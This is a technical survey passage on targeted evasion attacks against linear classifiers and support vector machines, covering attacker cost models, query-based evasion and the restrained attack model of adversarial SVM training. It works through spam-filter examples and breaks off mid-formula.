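# Targeted evasion of linear classifiers: modelling the attack inside support vector machine training

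## The classifier, the attacker and the meaning of "targeted"

An evasion attack changes an item so that an already trained classifier puts it in the wrong class. The standard example is a spammer who rewords a message until the filter lets it through. Attackers also try to evade systems that detect network intrusion, malware and credit card fraud. An attack is targeted when the attacker wants particular items put in a chosen class, rather than just more mistakes overall. Researchers have written the attacker's task as an optimisation problem in which every change is penalised or limited. They have then built this problem into the classifier's training, so that the finished classifier already allows for the attack. Much of this work concerns linear classifiers, especially the support vector machine (SVM), which is trained to separate two classes by a wide margin.

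### How a linear classifier decides

A spam filter does not work on the text of a message directly. It works on a list of numbers, the features, that software extracts from the text: whether a given word occurs, say, or how many links there are. The list for one message is an instance, x, and x_j is its jth feature. A linear classifier has a weight w_j for each feature and one constant, b. It multiplies every feature by its weight, adds up the products and the constant, and so arrives at the score:

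f(x) = w·x + b = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + … + b

A positive score puts the instance in the malicious class (label +1), and a negative score puts it in the innocuous class (label -1). Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, use an equivalent threshold in place of the constant and note that many spam filters of the time were linear. One example is naive Bayes, which adds up the logarithm of how many times more likely each word is in spam than in legitimate mail.

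A spam filter might use two continuous features, where x_1 measures how heavily a message uses sales vocabulary and x_2 how heavily it uses links. With weights w = (2, 1) and constant b = -3, a message with x = (3, 2) scores 2·3 + 1·2 - 3 = 5, so the filter classifies it as malicious. To get the message through, the spammer has to lower the score by more than 5 points. Reducing x_1 by one unit lowers it by 2 points, and reducing x_2 by one unit lowers it by 1.

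The instances that score zero form the boundary between the classes. In the example, the boundary is the line 2x_1 + x_2 = 3. With three features it would be a plane, and for any number of features it is called a hyperplane. The weight vector w is perpendicular to the boundary and so determines its orientation, while changing b shifts the boundary without rotating it.

### What the SVM's training optimises

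If some hyperplane separates the two classes in the training data, usually many do. The SVM takes the one that lies farthest from the nearest training instance, and that distance is the margin. Real data are rarely so tidy, and Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, extended the method to training data that no hyperplane separates without errors. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, state the resulting "soft-margin" problem this way:

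minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σ_i ξ_i over w, b and ξ

subject to y_i(w·x_i + b) ≥ 1 - ξ_i and ξ_i ≥ 0 for every training instance i

Here y_i is the label of the training instance x_i. The product y_i(w·x_i + b) is positive whenever the sign of the score agrees with the label. The constraint is stricter than this, since a malicious instance should score at least 1 and an innocuous one at most -1. The lines f(x) = 1 and f(x) = -1 lie on either side of the hyperplane, each at a distance of 1/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. A small first term therefore means a wide margin. With w = (2, 1), the length is √5 and the margin is about 0.45.

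The slack ξ_i is the amount by which instance i falls short of the constraint, and C sets the penalty on slack. A large C leads to fewer violations but a narrower margin. At the optimum, each slack equals the hinge loss of its instance, max(0, 1 - y·f(x)). The example message has label +1 and score 5, so its hinge loss is zero. If the spammer toned it down to (1, 1.5), it would score 0.5 and still be classified as malicious, but it would fall inside the margin and have a loss of 0.5. At (1, 0.5), it would score -0.5 and get through, with a loss of 1.5.

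As Biggio and colleagues explain, the optimal w is a weighted sum of training instances, and only instances that lie on the margin or violate it receive a non-zero weight. The defender could therefore delete a malicious training message with a score of 5 without changing the filter, yet a spammer might be able to edit that message across the boundary in a few minutes. Ordinary SVM training does not account for how easily an attacker could lower an instance's score.

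### Evasion and poisoning

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen. Evasion happens at deployment, when w and b are fixed and the attacker alters the instance to be classified. In an example from Biggio and colleagues, a spammer who knows that the filter penalises "cheap" writes "che4p" instead. Poisoning happens during training, when the attacker inserts or modifies training data so that the classifier learns bad values of w and b. NIST dates the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against software that generated signatures of computer worms, and the first against spam filters to 2008.

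In practice the two can overlap. Once the defender has collected enough "che4p" messages, they usually retrain the filter on them, so the training data then include text that a spammer wrote to evade the filter. The models of evasion ignore this overlap and assume that the training set is a sample the attacker has not influenced. They also assume that the attacker can alter only malicious instances, since a spammer has no access to other people's legitimate mail.

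### Two things called a target

The word "targeted" is ambiguous in this literature. In a footnote to *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) reserve "targeted" and "indiscriminate" for whether the attacker cares about specific samples or any samples. They treat whether the attacker wants a specific wrong class or would accept any wrong class as a separate property. NIST uses "targeted" for this second property, when the attacker selects the class. An attack by a spammer with a particular message to deliver is targeted in both senses, so the two usages rarely conflict for spam.

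With two classes, moreover, the second property is empty. A malicious message can go wrong in only one way, by passing as innocuous, and an attacker who wants "innocuous" wants exactly what an attacker who wants "any error" wants. With three or more classes they come apart. Suppose that the classifier computes one score per class, f_l(x) for class l, and picks the highest. An attacker who starts from true class k and would accept any error maximises

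max over l ≠ k of f_l(x') - f_k(x')

where x' is the altered instance. An attacker who insists on class t maximises

f_t(x') - max over l ≠ t of f_l(x')

Biggio and Roli illustrate the difference with a point in a plane divided among three classes. An attacker who accepts any error moves the point into the nearest rival class, while one who wants a particular class must move it to a region farther away. Any change that reaches the chosen class also causes an error, so a targeted attack always needs at least as large a change as an attack that accepts any error. In their tests with the iCub, a humanoid robot whose vision system distinguished 28 objects, the system classified an altered picture of a laundry detergent as a cup. An attacker who wanted a cup would have failed with any of the 26 other wrong answers.

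The other kind of target is a point rather than a class. *Adversarial Support Vector Machine Learning* (Zhou, Kantarcioglu and colleagues, 2012) describes an attacker who picks an innocuous target instance, z, to imitate, such as the average of the legitimate messages he has seen. He adds a displacement δ to the features of the malicious instance x, so that x + δ lies closer to z than x did. He will seldom move x all the way to z, because the disguise makes the attack less useful to him. A thief who spends only what a stolen credit card's owner would spend is harder to catch but steals less, and a spam message that has turned into an ordinary letter sells nothing. The altered instance's remaining value to the attacker is called its malicious utility. The paper's "restrained" attack model protects this utility by letting each feature move only toward z and only part of the way.

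So the class is what the attacker wants, and the target instance is a guide to getting there. The distinction matters because the two call for different knowledge. Somebody who knows w and b can work out which changes lower the score fastest and has no need of a z. Somebody who has never seen the filter can still collect legitimate mail and imitate it. The risk in that case is a poor estimate: nothing guarantees that z itself lies on the innocuous side of the hyperplane, and if it does not, even a perfect imitation fails. (Lowd and Meek, confusingly, use "target instance" for a third thing, the altered message itself, as opposed to the "base instance" that the spammer would most like to send.)

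### Why ordinary training fails

The SVM problem above uses only training data. Its solution will filter future mail well if that mail comes from the same source, which machine learning normally assumes. Biggio and colleagues call this the stationarity assumption and point out that the usual evaluation methods depend on it too. Cross-validation tests the classifier on a held-back part of the same data, so a classifier can do very well on the test and still fail badly when spammers react to the filter.

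Spammers also adapt to the filter, changing their messages to exploit wherever it is weakest. Most learning algorithms already allow for random noise, as Zhou and colleagues remark, and methods for "concept drift" allow for data that change slowly over time. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) explains that concept-drift methods do not solve the problem because they do not let the data change as a function of the classifier.

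Dalvi and colleagues measured the effects of both ordinary drift and deliberate attack. To imitate drift, they trained their filters on one collection of emails and tested them on another, and the results were only marginally worse than when they trained on the second collection. They then simulated a spammer attacking a naive Bayes filter on a collection called Ling-Spam, which has 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. The filter missed 94 of the 481 spam messages when they were unaltered. It missed all 481 when the spammer could add up to 20 words to each message and chose the words that counted most strongly as signs of legitimate mail. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, the filter missed 408. The simulated spammer knew the filter completely, which no real spammer does, and Lowd and Meek objected to this assumption a year later. The result still shows how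 far assuming stationarity can understate a filter's errors.

SVMs share this weakness with Naive Bayes. *Wild Patterns* describes spammers' tricks against linear text classifiers in general, and *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) mentions a study in which altered emails disrupted other traditional filters, including a linear SVM.

### From a spam game to the SVM

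The same paper by Dalvi and colleagues contained the first defence of the kind relevant to the SVM. It treats filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary, each with gains and losses. The spammer gains 20 units for every spam message that gets through and loses one unit for every word added or replaced. He leaves a message unchanged if disguising it would lose him more than he would gain. The defender works out the spammer's best attack in advance and builds a second filter around it. For each incoming message, this filter adds up the probabilities of all the spam messages that the spammer would have turned into that message, and uses the sum in place of the ordinary probability that a spam message looks like that.

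The second filter missed 93 messages when spammers added words, one fewer than the plain filter missed with no attack. Its false alarms fell from two to none, because when spammers disguise nearly all their mail, suspicious mail without a disguise is more likely to be legitimate. When spammers used synonyms instead, it missed 164 messages. These are best-case figures, since the filter faced exactly the attack it was built for. When Dalvi and colleagues ran the word-adding contest for more rounds, it never reached a stable state. The innocent-looking words that spammers added in one round became suspicious in the next, the spammers dropped them, and a round later the words were useful again.

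Biggio and Roli date the field of adversarial machine learning to this paper. NIST traces it further back, to 1988 work by Kearns and Li on how much malicious error a learning algorithm can tolerate in its data, though that work seems closer to poisoning than to evasion.

Dalvi and colleagues hoped to extend their ideas to other classifiers, including support vector machines (SVMs). Later researchers did this in several ways. In *Nightmare at Test Time* (2006), Globerson and Roweis started from the observation that a classifier should not rely too heavily on any single feature. Zhou and colleagues summarise the method as training an SVM to minimise the hinge loss in the worst case where up to K features vanish at test time, which covers a spammer who deletes the words that most strongly indicate spam. Others trained classifiers to withstand data that could lie anywhere within given intervals,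 or modelled the problem as a game in which one side commits to a strategy first and the other responds.

The adversarial SVM that Zhou and colleagues published in 2012 keeps the soft-margin problem but replaces the hinge loss of each malicious instance with the largest hinge loss an attacker could cause within stated limits on δ. Unlike Dalvi and colleagues, they did not give the attacker a list of gains and costs. Two of the same researchers, Kantarcioglu and Xi, explain in their survey *Adversarial Data Mining* that the model therefore assumes that, within the limits, the attacker gains in proportion to the defender's loss. This is a crude approximation for a spammer, since the most thoroughly disguised message is rarely the one that sells best, and the limits on δ have to compensate for the inaccuracy.

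## The cheapest change that gives an instance the chosen class

Before a defender can plan for an attack, someone has to work out what the best attack is. The easiest case is a filter that is already trained and whose weights the attacker knows. He holds a malicious instance x with a positive score and looks for the displacement δ that solves

minimise cost(δ)

subject to w·(x + δ) + b ≤ -ε

The small positive number ε puts the altered instance just past the hyperplane, since an instance exactly on it has no clear class. The left-hand side of the constraint equals f(x) + w·δ, so the attacker needs a δ that lowers the score by at least D = f(x) + ε. The example message x = (3, 2) scores 5 under the weights w = (2, 1) and the constant b = -3, so D is 5 if we ignore ε.

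Many displacements lower the score by 5. The spammer could change the message by (-2.5, 0), (-2, -1) or (-1.5, -2), and each would bring it to the hyperplane. Which one is cheapest depends on how he measures cost.

### Three measures of cost

If the cost is the straight-line distance between the old and new instances, the attacker should move perpendicular to the hyperplane, in the direction of −w. A step of length r in that direction lowers the score by r‖w‖, and no other direction lowers it faster. The shortest step that lowers the score by the required D therefore has length D/‖w‖.

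Suppose instead that the cost is the sum of the absolute changes to the features. A unit of change adds the same amount to the cost for every feature, but lowers the score by |w_j| for feature j. The attacker should therefore change only the feature with the largest absolute weight.

If only the largest single change counts, the attacker instead changes every feature. Once he has changed one feature by an amount t, changing the others by t does not increase the largest change. He moves each feature in whichever direction lowers the score, and the score falls by t times the sum of the absolute weights.

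| Cost of the change | Least cost | In the example | Change | Altered message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance | D divided by the length of w | 5/√5 = 2.24 | (-2, -1) | (1, 1) |
| Sum of absolute changes | D divided by the largest absolute weight | 5/2 = 2.5 | (-2.5, 0) | (0.5, 2) |
| Largest single change | D divided by the sum of absolute weights | 5/3 = 1.67 | (-1.67, -1.67) | (1.33, 0.33) |

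The three costs are in different units, so the table doesn't show that the last attack is the cheapest. Biggio and colleagues let the measure depend on the application. For spam, researchers often count the modified words. For a malicious PDF, the relevant measure might be how much the file grows, because larger files take longer to transfer and so infect fewer machines.

Su, Li and Cui (2022), in *Optimization Models and Interpretations for Three Types of Adversarial Perturbations*, prove the straight-line result for a trained SVM and test it on images. They trained one linear SVM to tell handwritten zeros from ones and another to tell photographs of dogs from photographs of trucks. Treated as a vector, the average digit image had a length of 8.79, and the average change needed to flip its class had a length of 1.74, about a fifth of that. For the photographs, the figures were 30.45 and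 0.13, a change of less than half a percent, which the human eye can hardly see.

Su and colleagues connect this difference to the number of features, which is 784 for a digit and 3,072 for a photograph. This is plausible because many small weights can add up to a long w. But they also trained the photograph classifier on only 3,891 images, and an SVM with almost as many features as training images may have a narrow margin for that reason alone. The attack is fast because a formula gives the change directly. Computing the change for a digit took about half a millisecond, while training the classifier took 1.37 seconds.

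In the formula, the direction of the change depends on w and not on x, so a spammer can work it out once and apply the same displacement to every message. Su and colleagues apply one change of length 2 to a set of zeros, and the classifier then takes all of them for ones. A single displacement cannot work on both classes, because whatever lowers the scores of malicious instances also pushes innocuous ones deeper into their own side. Su and colleagues prove that the share of instances it causes to be misclassified can never exceed the share of the larger class. This limit does not hinder the spammer, who is not trying to get legitimate mail blocked.

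### Prices and limits for single features

Some changes hurt the attacker more than others. Lowd and Meek use a cost function in which each feature has its own unit cost c_j, and the cost of a change is the sum of c_j|δ_j| over all features. They suggest that removing the product's name from a spam message would cost more than removing most other words.

When each feature has its own cost per unit of change, the best feature to change is the one with the highest ratio |w_j|/c_j, the drop in score per unit of cost. Suppose that toning down the sales vocabulary (x_1) costs 3 per unit and removing links (x_2) costs 1. The ratios are 2/3 and 1, so the spammer switches from feature 1 to feature 2, even though feature 2 has the smaller weight. In principle, the total cost is 5, compared with 7.5 for the same drop through feature 1.

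He cannot do this, since x_2 starts at 2 and a message cannot have fewer than zero links. He has to remove all the links, which costs 2 and lowers the score by 2 points. To lower it by the other 3 points, he reduces the vocabulary feature x_1 by 1.5 units, which costs 4.5. The total cost is 6.5 and the altered message is (1.5, 0). The same rule works for any number of features: he uses up the feature with the best ratio, then goes to the next best. Moving any part of the change to a feature with a worse ratio would raise the cost.

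The per-feature penalties c_j have a milder effect if the attacker minimises the sum of c_j·δ_j², where δ_j is the change to feature j. The attacker still changes every feature with a non-zero weight, but in proportion to w_j/c_j instead of w_j.

### When there are more than two classes

With three or more classes, an attacker who needs class t has to make its score higher than every other class's score:

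minimise cost(δ)

subject to f_t(x + δ) ≥ f_l(x + δ) + ε for every class l ≠ t

The problem has one constraint, linear in δ, for each rival class, so standard software solves it quickly. It is a quadratic programme for straight-line distance and a linear programme for the other two costs.

A small example has three classes with weight vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (-1, -1) and no constants. The instance x = (2, 1) gets the scores 2, 1 and -3, so it belongs to class 1. To reach class 2, the attacker has to close a gap of 1 point. The difference between the two weight vectors, (1, -1), has length √2, so x has to move a straight-line distance of 1/√2 = 0.71. To reach class 3, the attacker has to close a gap of 5 points. The difference is now (2, 1), with length √5, so the distance is 5/√5 = 2.24, about three times as far as to class 2.

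The problem needs a constraint for every rival class, because a third class may score higher at the nearest point on the boundary between the present class and the wanted one. If the instance were (2, 1.5), the shortest route to the boundary between classes 1 and 3 would have length 2.46 and end at (-0.2, 0.4), where class 2 has the highest score. The nearest point where class 3 at least ties with both rivals is the origin, at a distance of 2.5.

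An attacker who would accept any error needs only one rival class to overtake the present one, so he can compute the distance to each rival separately and take the smallest. Su and colleagues give this solution in closed form for SVMs with several classes. If x is in class s, the distance to rival l is

(f_s(x) - f_l(x)) / ‖w_s - w_l‖

and the attack moves x straight toward the rival for which this is smallest. In the example, their formula gives 0.71 and class 2. It is the right answer to the question they ask, but an attacker who needs class 3 cannot use it.

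### When only a few features may change

Sometimes the attacker can change only a few features. In *Difference of Convex programming in adversarial SVM*, Astorino, Gaudioso and colleagues (2025) minimise the largest change to any feature, under the condition that at most k features change. Standard methods have difficulty with this condition because even a tiny change to a feature raises the count by one. The paper therefore uses the sum of all absolute changes minus the sum of the k largest, which is zero exactly when at most k features have changed. This difference is added to the objective as a penalty. Because both sums are convex functions, an algorithm for differences of convex functions can search for the minimum step by step.

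"Targeted evasion of linear classifiers" tests the attack on eight synthetic datasets with 10 or 30 features and on seven real ones with 8 to 60, including medical records and sonar readings. For every correctly classified instance, it divides the largest change by the instance's largest feature value. In the first synthetic set, this ratio averaged 0.61 when all 10 features could change and 0.89 when only 5 could. The ratios were much larger on the real sets. In "australian", which has 14 features, the ratio was 5.68 when all the features could change and 7.16 when only half could. Changes that large would probably take many features outside any realistic range, and nothing in the model prevents this.

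Astorino and colleagues also count an attack as successful too early. They call an instance misclassified once it has left its own side of the margin, which for a malicious instance means a score below 1, but the classifier uses the sign of the score. Under their condition, the example message would need to lose only 4 points, which would take a change of 1.33 to each feature. The result, (1.67, 0.67), scores 1, and the filter would still block it even if it scored slightly lower. A message that starts with a score of exactly 1 would need practically no change. The published change sizes are therefore too small for real evasion, although replacing the condition with f(x + δ) ≤ -ε would easily fix this.

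More surprisingly, the problem does not need an iterative algorithm at all. If the largest permitted change is t, then changing feature j lowers the score by at most t|w_j|. With k features to choose, the attacker takes the k largest absolute weights, and the most he can lower the score is t times their sum. Hence the smallest sufficient t is

D / (sum of the k largest absolute weights)

and he attains it by changing each of those k features by exactly t. For the example message, this gives 5/2 = 2.5 if one feature may change and 5/3 = 1.67 if both may. Under the looser success condition of Astorino and colleagues, the formula is the same with D = f(x) - 1.

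The formula can be used to check the published results, and some of them cannot be optimal. Allowing more features can never make the attack need a larger change, because the attacker can ignore the extra ones. Yet in the second synthetic set the average ratio rises from 0.35 with 21 features to 0.49 with all 30. With no limit on the number of features, the optimum changes every feature by the same amount, but the published solutions for that case changed only 25 on average.

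The published figures for the real dataset "breast", which has 10 features, fail a different test. The five largest weights must make up at least half of the total, so restricting the attacker to five features can at most double the size of the change needed. The figures rise from 1.25 to 2.76, a factor of 2.2. The broad finding that sparser attacks need larger changes still holds because it follows from the formula, but the individual numbers are better read as the output of one solver with particular settings.

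A simple algorithm is still enough when the features have limited ranges. Suppose feature j can move by at most r_j in the direction that lowers the score. For a given t, changing it can lower the score by |w_j| min(t, r_j), and the attacker adds up the k largest of these amounts. The total never falls as t grows, so he can find the smallest sufficient t by bisection.

### Going further than the boundary

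If an attacker stops just past the hyperplane, the defender could catch him by moving the threshold a little, though this would cause a few more false alarms. The attacker that Biggio and colleagues describe therefore sets a maximum distance from the original instance and makes the score as low as he can within it. For a linear classifier and straight-line distance, the best direction is still directly against w, so only the distance he moves changes. With a maximum distance of 3, the spammer could lower the example message's score from 5 to about -1.7, if no feature hit a limit on the way.

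For classifiers with curved boundaries there is no such formula, and the attacker has to descend step by step. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, present a gradient-based attack for this purpose and use it to evade detectors of malware in PDF files. The chapter on SVMs by largely the same group gives the objective in detail. In the notation used here, with x' for the altered instance, it is

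minimise f(x') - (λ/n) Σ_i K((x' - x_i)/h)

subject to d(x', x) ≤ d_max

The sum runs over n innocuous instances x_i that the attacker has collected. K is largest when x' equals x_i and decreases as they move apart, at a rate set by h. The sum estimates how densely innocuous instances lie around x'. The weight λ sets how much this density counts relative to the score. When λ = 0, the attack uses only the score.

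The attack includes a density term because a classifier's score is unreliable in regions where it had no training data. Descent on a curved score function can enter such a region and stop where the function is flat, with the instance still classified as malicious. The risk is greater for an attacker who does not know the real classifier and trains a substitute on his own data. The substitute may agree with the real classifier near ordinary messages but not elsewhere, so he may wrongly believe that he has evaded detection. The density term moves the altered instance toward regions where legitimate data are common and both classifiers are likely to be right.

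The attacker starts from the original instance and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction in which the objective falls fastest. If a step goes beyond the maximum distance, he projects the point back to the edge of the permitted region. He stops when the objective no longer falls noticeably. Where features are counts or yes-or-no values, he changes one feature at a time, choosing the one with the largest gradient among those he can change.

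Biggio and colleagues show the effect of the density term by altering an image of a handwritten "3" so that a linear SVM trained on 100 images classifies it as a "7". Without the term, the score fell quickly and the SVM classified the image as a "7", though to a person it hardly looked like one. With the term (λ = 10), the score fell more slowly and the final image looked like a mixture of the two digits.

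Their test on PDF files is closer to a real attack. The features were counts of about 100 keywords that describe a file's structure. Removing an object from a PDF can easily break it, so the simulated attacker could only add keywords, and no count could exceed 100. With each classifier set to raise false alarms on 0.5% of legitimate files, 5 to 10 added keywords were almost always enough to evade the linear SVM, whatever value of C was used in training. The attack raised the count of the most useful keyword to its limit and then moved to the next, following the rule for the sum of absolute changes. An attacker who did not know the SVM but had trained a substitute on 100 files labelled by it succeeded only slightly less often.

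Adding the density term made the attack on the linear SVM less successful. This is to be expected, because a linear classifier's score falls at the same rate everywhere in the direction against w, so there are no flat regions in which the attack could get stuck. Any distance the attacker uses to make a file resemble legitimate ones is no longer available for lowering the score. Biggio and colleagues mention a related drawback for classifiers in general. The term can lead the attacker to overlook successful changes in empty regions, especially when the maximum distance is small. An attacker facing a known linear filter therefore has reason to imitate legitimate data only if something other than the score requires it, such as a second detector that looks for unusual files.

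### An attacker who can only send queries

Most spammers do not know the filter's weights, but many can open an email account behind the filter and see what arrives. Lowd and Meek ask how well such an attacker can do. He may submit any instance he likes, and learns only whether the filter classifies it as malicious. He starts with one instance that the filter blocks, one that it lets through, a base instance that he would most like to send, and a penalty for changing each feature. He aims to find, with a reasonable number of queries, an instance that gets through with a total penalty close to the lowest possible.

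For continuous features they give a procedure that works for any linear classifier. On the running example it goes as follows:

1. The spammer starts from the blocked message (3, 2) and changes one feature at a time to match a message that gets through, say (0, 0). At (3, 0) the filter still blocks him, and at (0, 0) it does not. The last change was to feature 1, so feature 1 must have a non-zero weight.
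2. He keeps x_2 at 0 and narrows down the value of x_1 at which the filter changes its answer, halving the interval with each query. The value is 1.5.
3. He steps one unit further into the innocuous side, to (0.5, 0), and raises x_2 until the filter blocks the message again. This happens at x_2 = 2. Two units of feature 2 offset one unit of feature 1, so w_2 is half of w_1. With more features, he would repeat this step for each of them.
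4. He picks the feature with the highest ratio of weight to price and changes it in the base message until the message gets through.

If changing either feature costs 1 per unit and (3, 2) is also the base message, the attacker ends up at (0.5, 2) for a cost of 2.5, the same as an attacker with full knowledge of the filter. He never learns that the weights are 2 and 1 and the constant is -3, but he does not need their exact values, because doubling all three would not change any of the filter's decisions.

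Each search stops at a finite precision, so the attacker's estimates of the weights are slightly off and he may choose a feature that is not quite the best. Any feature he mistakes for the best must be nearly as good, however, and Lowd and Meek prove that he can get as close to the minimum cost as he likes. The number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of features and the number of digits in the weights and starting instances. Very small weights could make the search in step 3 long, but he can use the feature costs to decide when to stop, because a feature with a tiny weight cannot have the best ratio unless its cost is also very low.

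The guarantee assumes that a single feature can move as far as necessary, which failed in the example with prices of 3 and 1 as soon as the links ran out. It also assumes that the attacker can build a message with any feature values he wants. Kantarcioglu and Xi remark that a cost function over all instances essentially requires him to know the entire feature space. Lowd and Meek call these assumptions an idealisation but note that in many domains an attacker can at least guess the features. An attacker who trains a substitute classifier, as in the PDF experiment, also needs to know the features, and he has no such guarantee.

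Later work showed that the attacker does not need to reconstruct the weights. Nelson, Rubinstein and Huang (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, consider all classifiers that split the instances into two regions, at least one of which is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. This family includes linear classifiers, since both sides of a hyperplane are convex, and some anomaly detectors that treat everything outside a sphere as suspicious. For costs based on the sum of absolute changes, the attacker can get close to the minimum cost with polynomially many queries, whichever region is convex. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) explains that the method had to differ from Lowd and Meek's procedure because it is hard to estimate the whole boundary of a general convex region, but not to find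 one low-cost point beyond it.

### Passing as one particular person

A query-only attacker may also need to be accepted as one chosen person. Tapal and Bagley (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Neural Biomarker Identification Systems*, study systems that recognise people by electrical recordings of their brain activity (EEG). The attacker alters a recording of somebody, submits it under the name of a particular enrolled person and learns only whether the system accepts it. One of the systems they tested has a separate linear SVM for each enrolled person, so the attacker needs to pass only one threshold, as in the two-class problem, rather than outscore every rival identity. But the SVM is linear in features that software computes from the recording, not in the recording itself, so the closed forms do not give the required change to the signal.

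Tapal and Bagley's main attacker tries eight kinds of alteration, such as adding noise or mixing one electrode's signal into another's, and gradually favours the kinds that get recordings accepted with little change. The gains over an impostor who submits an unaltered recording are small. One simple system they attack compares each recording with a stored average. For recordings of people watching rapidly changing images, the alterations raised this system's acceptance rate from 10.3% to 13.5% in one dataset and from 11.1% to 16.2% in another. For recordings of people at rest, the system accepted between 81% and 90% of unaltered impostor recordings, and the alterations made acceptance slightly less likely.

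The linear SVM was no safer for people at rest, accepting 74% to 84% of the altered recordings. On the recordings made with images, it accepted only about 1% of this attacker's attempts, but 19% to 20% of those from two attackers that generated alterations with neural networks. A low success rate for one query strategy is therefore weak evidence that a classifier is secure. A high success rate can be equally misleading without the rate for unaltered recordings, because the system may accept most impostors even without an attack.

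## The target instance and the limits on moving toward it

A spammer knows what he would lose with each change to a message, but the defender can only guess how much the spammer would be willing to change. Zhou and colleagues express this guess as limits on the displacement δ in two attack models, free-range and restrained.

### The free-range attack

The free-range model uses only the smallest and largest values that each feature can take, min_j and max_j. The attacker may change feature j by any δ_j that satisfies

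C_f(min_j - x_j) ≤ δ_j ≤ C_f(max_j - x_j)

The constant C_f, which lies between 0 and 1, is the largest fraction of the distance to either end of its range that a feature may move. If the sales vocabulary feature ranges from 0 to 4 and a message has a value of 3, a C_f of 0.5 lets the spammer lower it by up to 1.5 or raise it by up to 0.5. When C_f is 0 he can change nothing, and when it is 1 he can give the feature any value in the range.

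Some features have no natural maximum. For a feature with a bell-shaped distribution, Zhou and colleagues suggest using the 0.01 and 0.99 quantiles as the ends of the range, which leaves out a few extreme values. But if a message has 5 units of vocabulary and the range ends at 4, both limits on δ_j are negative, so the attacker in the model has to reduce the feature even when he would rather leave it alone. Replacing a negative upper limit or a positive lower limit with zero would fix this.

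With C_f = 1, the model covers any change that keeps the features within their ranges, including changes that no spammer would make, such as deleting all the sales words and all the links.

### The restrained attack

In the restrained model, the attacker picks an innocuous target instance z and moves each feature some share s_j of the way toward it:

δ_j = s_j(z_j - x_j), with 0 ≤ s_j ≤ a_j

a_j = C_ξ(1 - C_δ|z_j - x_j| / (|x_j| + |z_j|))

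The fraction in the second line is the relative gap between x_j and z_j. It is 0 when the two values are equal and 1 when one of them is zero or they have opposite signs. For two positive values it depends only on their ratio. The gap is 1/3 if x_j is twice z_j, 1/2 if it is three times z_j, and 0.82 if it is ten times z_j.

Zhou and colleagues write the same limits without s_j:

0 ≤ (z_j - x_j)δ_j ≤ a_j(z_j - x_j)²

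When x_j and z_j differ, (z_j - x_j)² is positive, and dividing the paper's inequality by it gives 0 ≤ s_j ≤ a_j, where s_j = δ_j/(z_j - x_j). The lower bound keeps the movement in the direction of the target, and the upper bound limits its length. When x_j and z_j are equal, the paper's inequality reduces to 0 ≤ 0 ≤ 0, which does not restrict δ_j. A separate condition in the paper, |δ_j| ≤ |z_j - x_j|, prevents movement in this case. The version with s_j doesn't need this condition, because any share of a zero gap is zero.

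The formula includes the relative gap so that the attack keeps its malicious utility. In an example from Kantarcioglu and Xi, an intruder copying data out of a network can slow the download to avoid detection, but he gets nothing if the speed drops to zero. The model assumes that the larger the relative gap between a feature and its target, the smaller the share of that gap the attacker can close without losing too much of that utility.

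### What the constants mean

| Constant | Attack model | At 0 | At 1 | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C_f | Free-range | No change | Any value in the range | Higher C_f |
| C_ξ | Restrained | No change | Share depends only on C_δ and the relative gap | Higher C_ξ |
| C_δ | Restrained | Relative gap has no effect | Share shrinks to zero as the relative gap reaches 1 | Lower C_δ |

A high C_δ describes an attacker who changes his message little because he insists on keeping most of its malicious utility. As C_δ falls, he will sacrifice more of that utility to evade the classifier, and with C_δ = 0 and C_ξ = 1 he may turn x into z completely. Zhou and colleagues introduce C_δ as a constant that models the loss of malicious utility, which is easy to misread as meaning that a higher value is a greater loss.

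C_ξ scales all the shares up or down. Zhou and colleagues added it for data in which the two classes nearly touch. In such data, a slight change is enough to cross the boundary, and even C_δ = 1 can allow more movement than an attacker needs. They advise fixing one of the two constants at 1 and varying the other.

The constants can also differ from feature to feature. If the spammer cannot change the sales vocabulary, for instance because it includes the product's name, the defender can set C_ξ to zero for that feature only. But the constants cannot express every restriction. The attacker in the PDF experiment could add keywords but not remove them, whereas C_f scales the allowed movement in both directions. A defender using the free-range model for PDF files would have to set the lower limit on each δ_j to zero by hand.

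### Choosing the target instance

An attacker can choose z in several ways, depending on what he knows about legitimate mail. The simplest choice is the centroid, the average of the legitimate messages he has collected. He needs only the mean of each feature, and he can use the same z for all his spam. But the centroid may not resemble any real message. If half of the legitimate mail consists of newsletters full of links and the other half of personal notes without any, the centroid has a moderate number of links, which hardly any legitimate message has.

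He could instead imitate one message he has seen. He needs only that example, and its features certainly occur together in real mail. But the message may be unusual, and he cannot tell from it alone whether the filter would block it by mistake. Third, he could generate an artificial message from an estimate of the whole distribution of legitimate mail. This takes the most knowledge, because he has to estimate how the features vary together as well as their averages, but it gives him as many different targets as he likes.

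Ideally the attacker would choose a separate z for each x, one that requires little change to approach and is sure to get past the classifier. Zhou and colleagues consider this unrealistic in most cases because it requires extensive knowledge of the feature space and sometimes of the learning algorithm. Biggio and colleagues add a density term to their attack, which avoids this choice because it does not commit the attacker to one point. They call it the "mimicry" component, after attacks in which an intruder disguises malicious network packets as ordinary traffic.

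How well an attacker can estimate legitimate data depends on the application. Weerasinghe, Erfani and colleagues (2019), in *Support vector machines resilient against training data integrity attacks*, adapt the restrained attack with the centroid as the target. They assume that the attacker knows the distribution of the innocuous data, which they admit exaggerates the attacker's abilities. But they point out that someone who supplies data through a crowdsourcing marketplace could approximate the distribution from what honest suppliers deliver. Biggio and colleagues mention that an attacker could also record network traffic while the classifier is running.

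The defender has to guess which z the attacker will use. Zhou and colleagues use the centroid of the innocuous data as z in their defence. They say that randomly chosen innocuous instances gave similar results, but do not publish the figures.

### The attacker's best reply

Under either set of limits, the worst attack on a linear classifier is easy to find. A restrained attack changes the score to

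f(x + δ) = f(x) + Σ_j s_j w_j(z_j - x_j)

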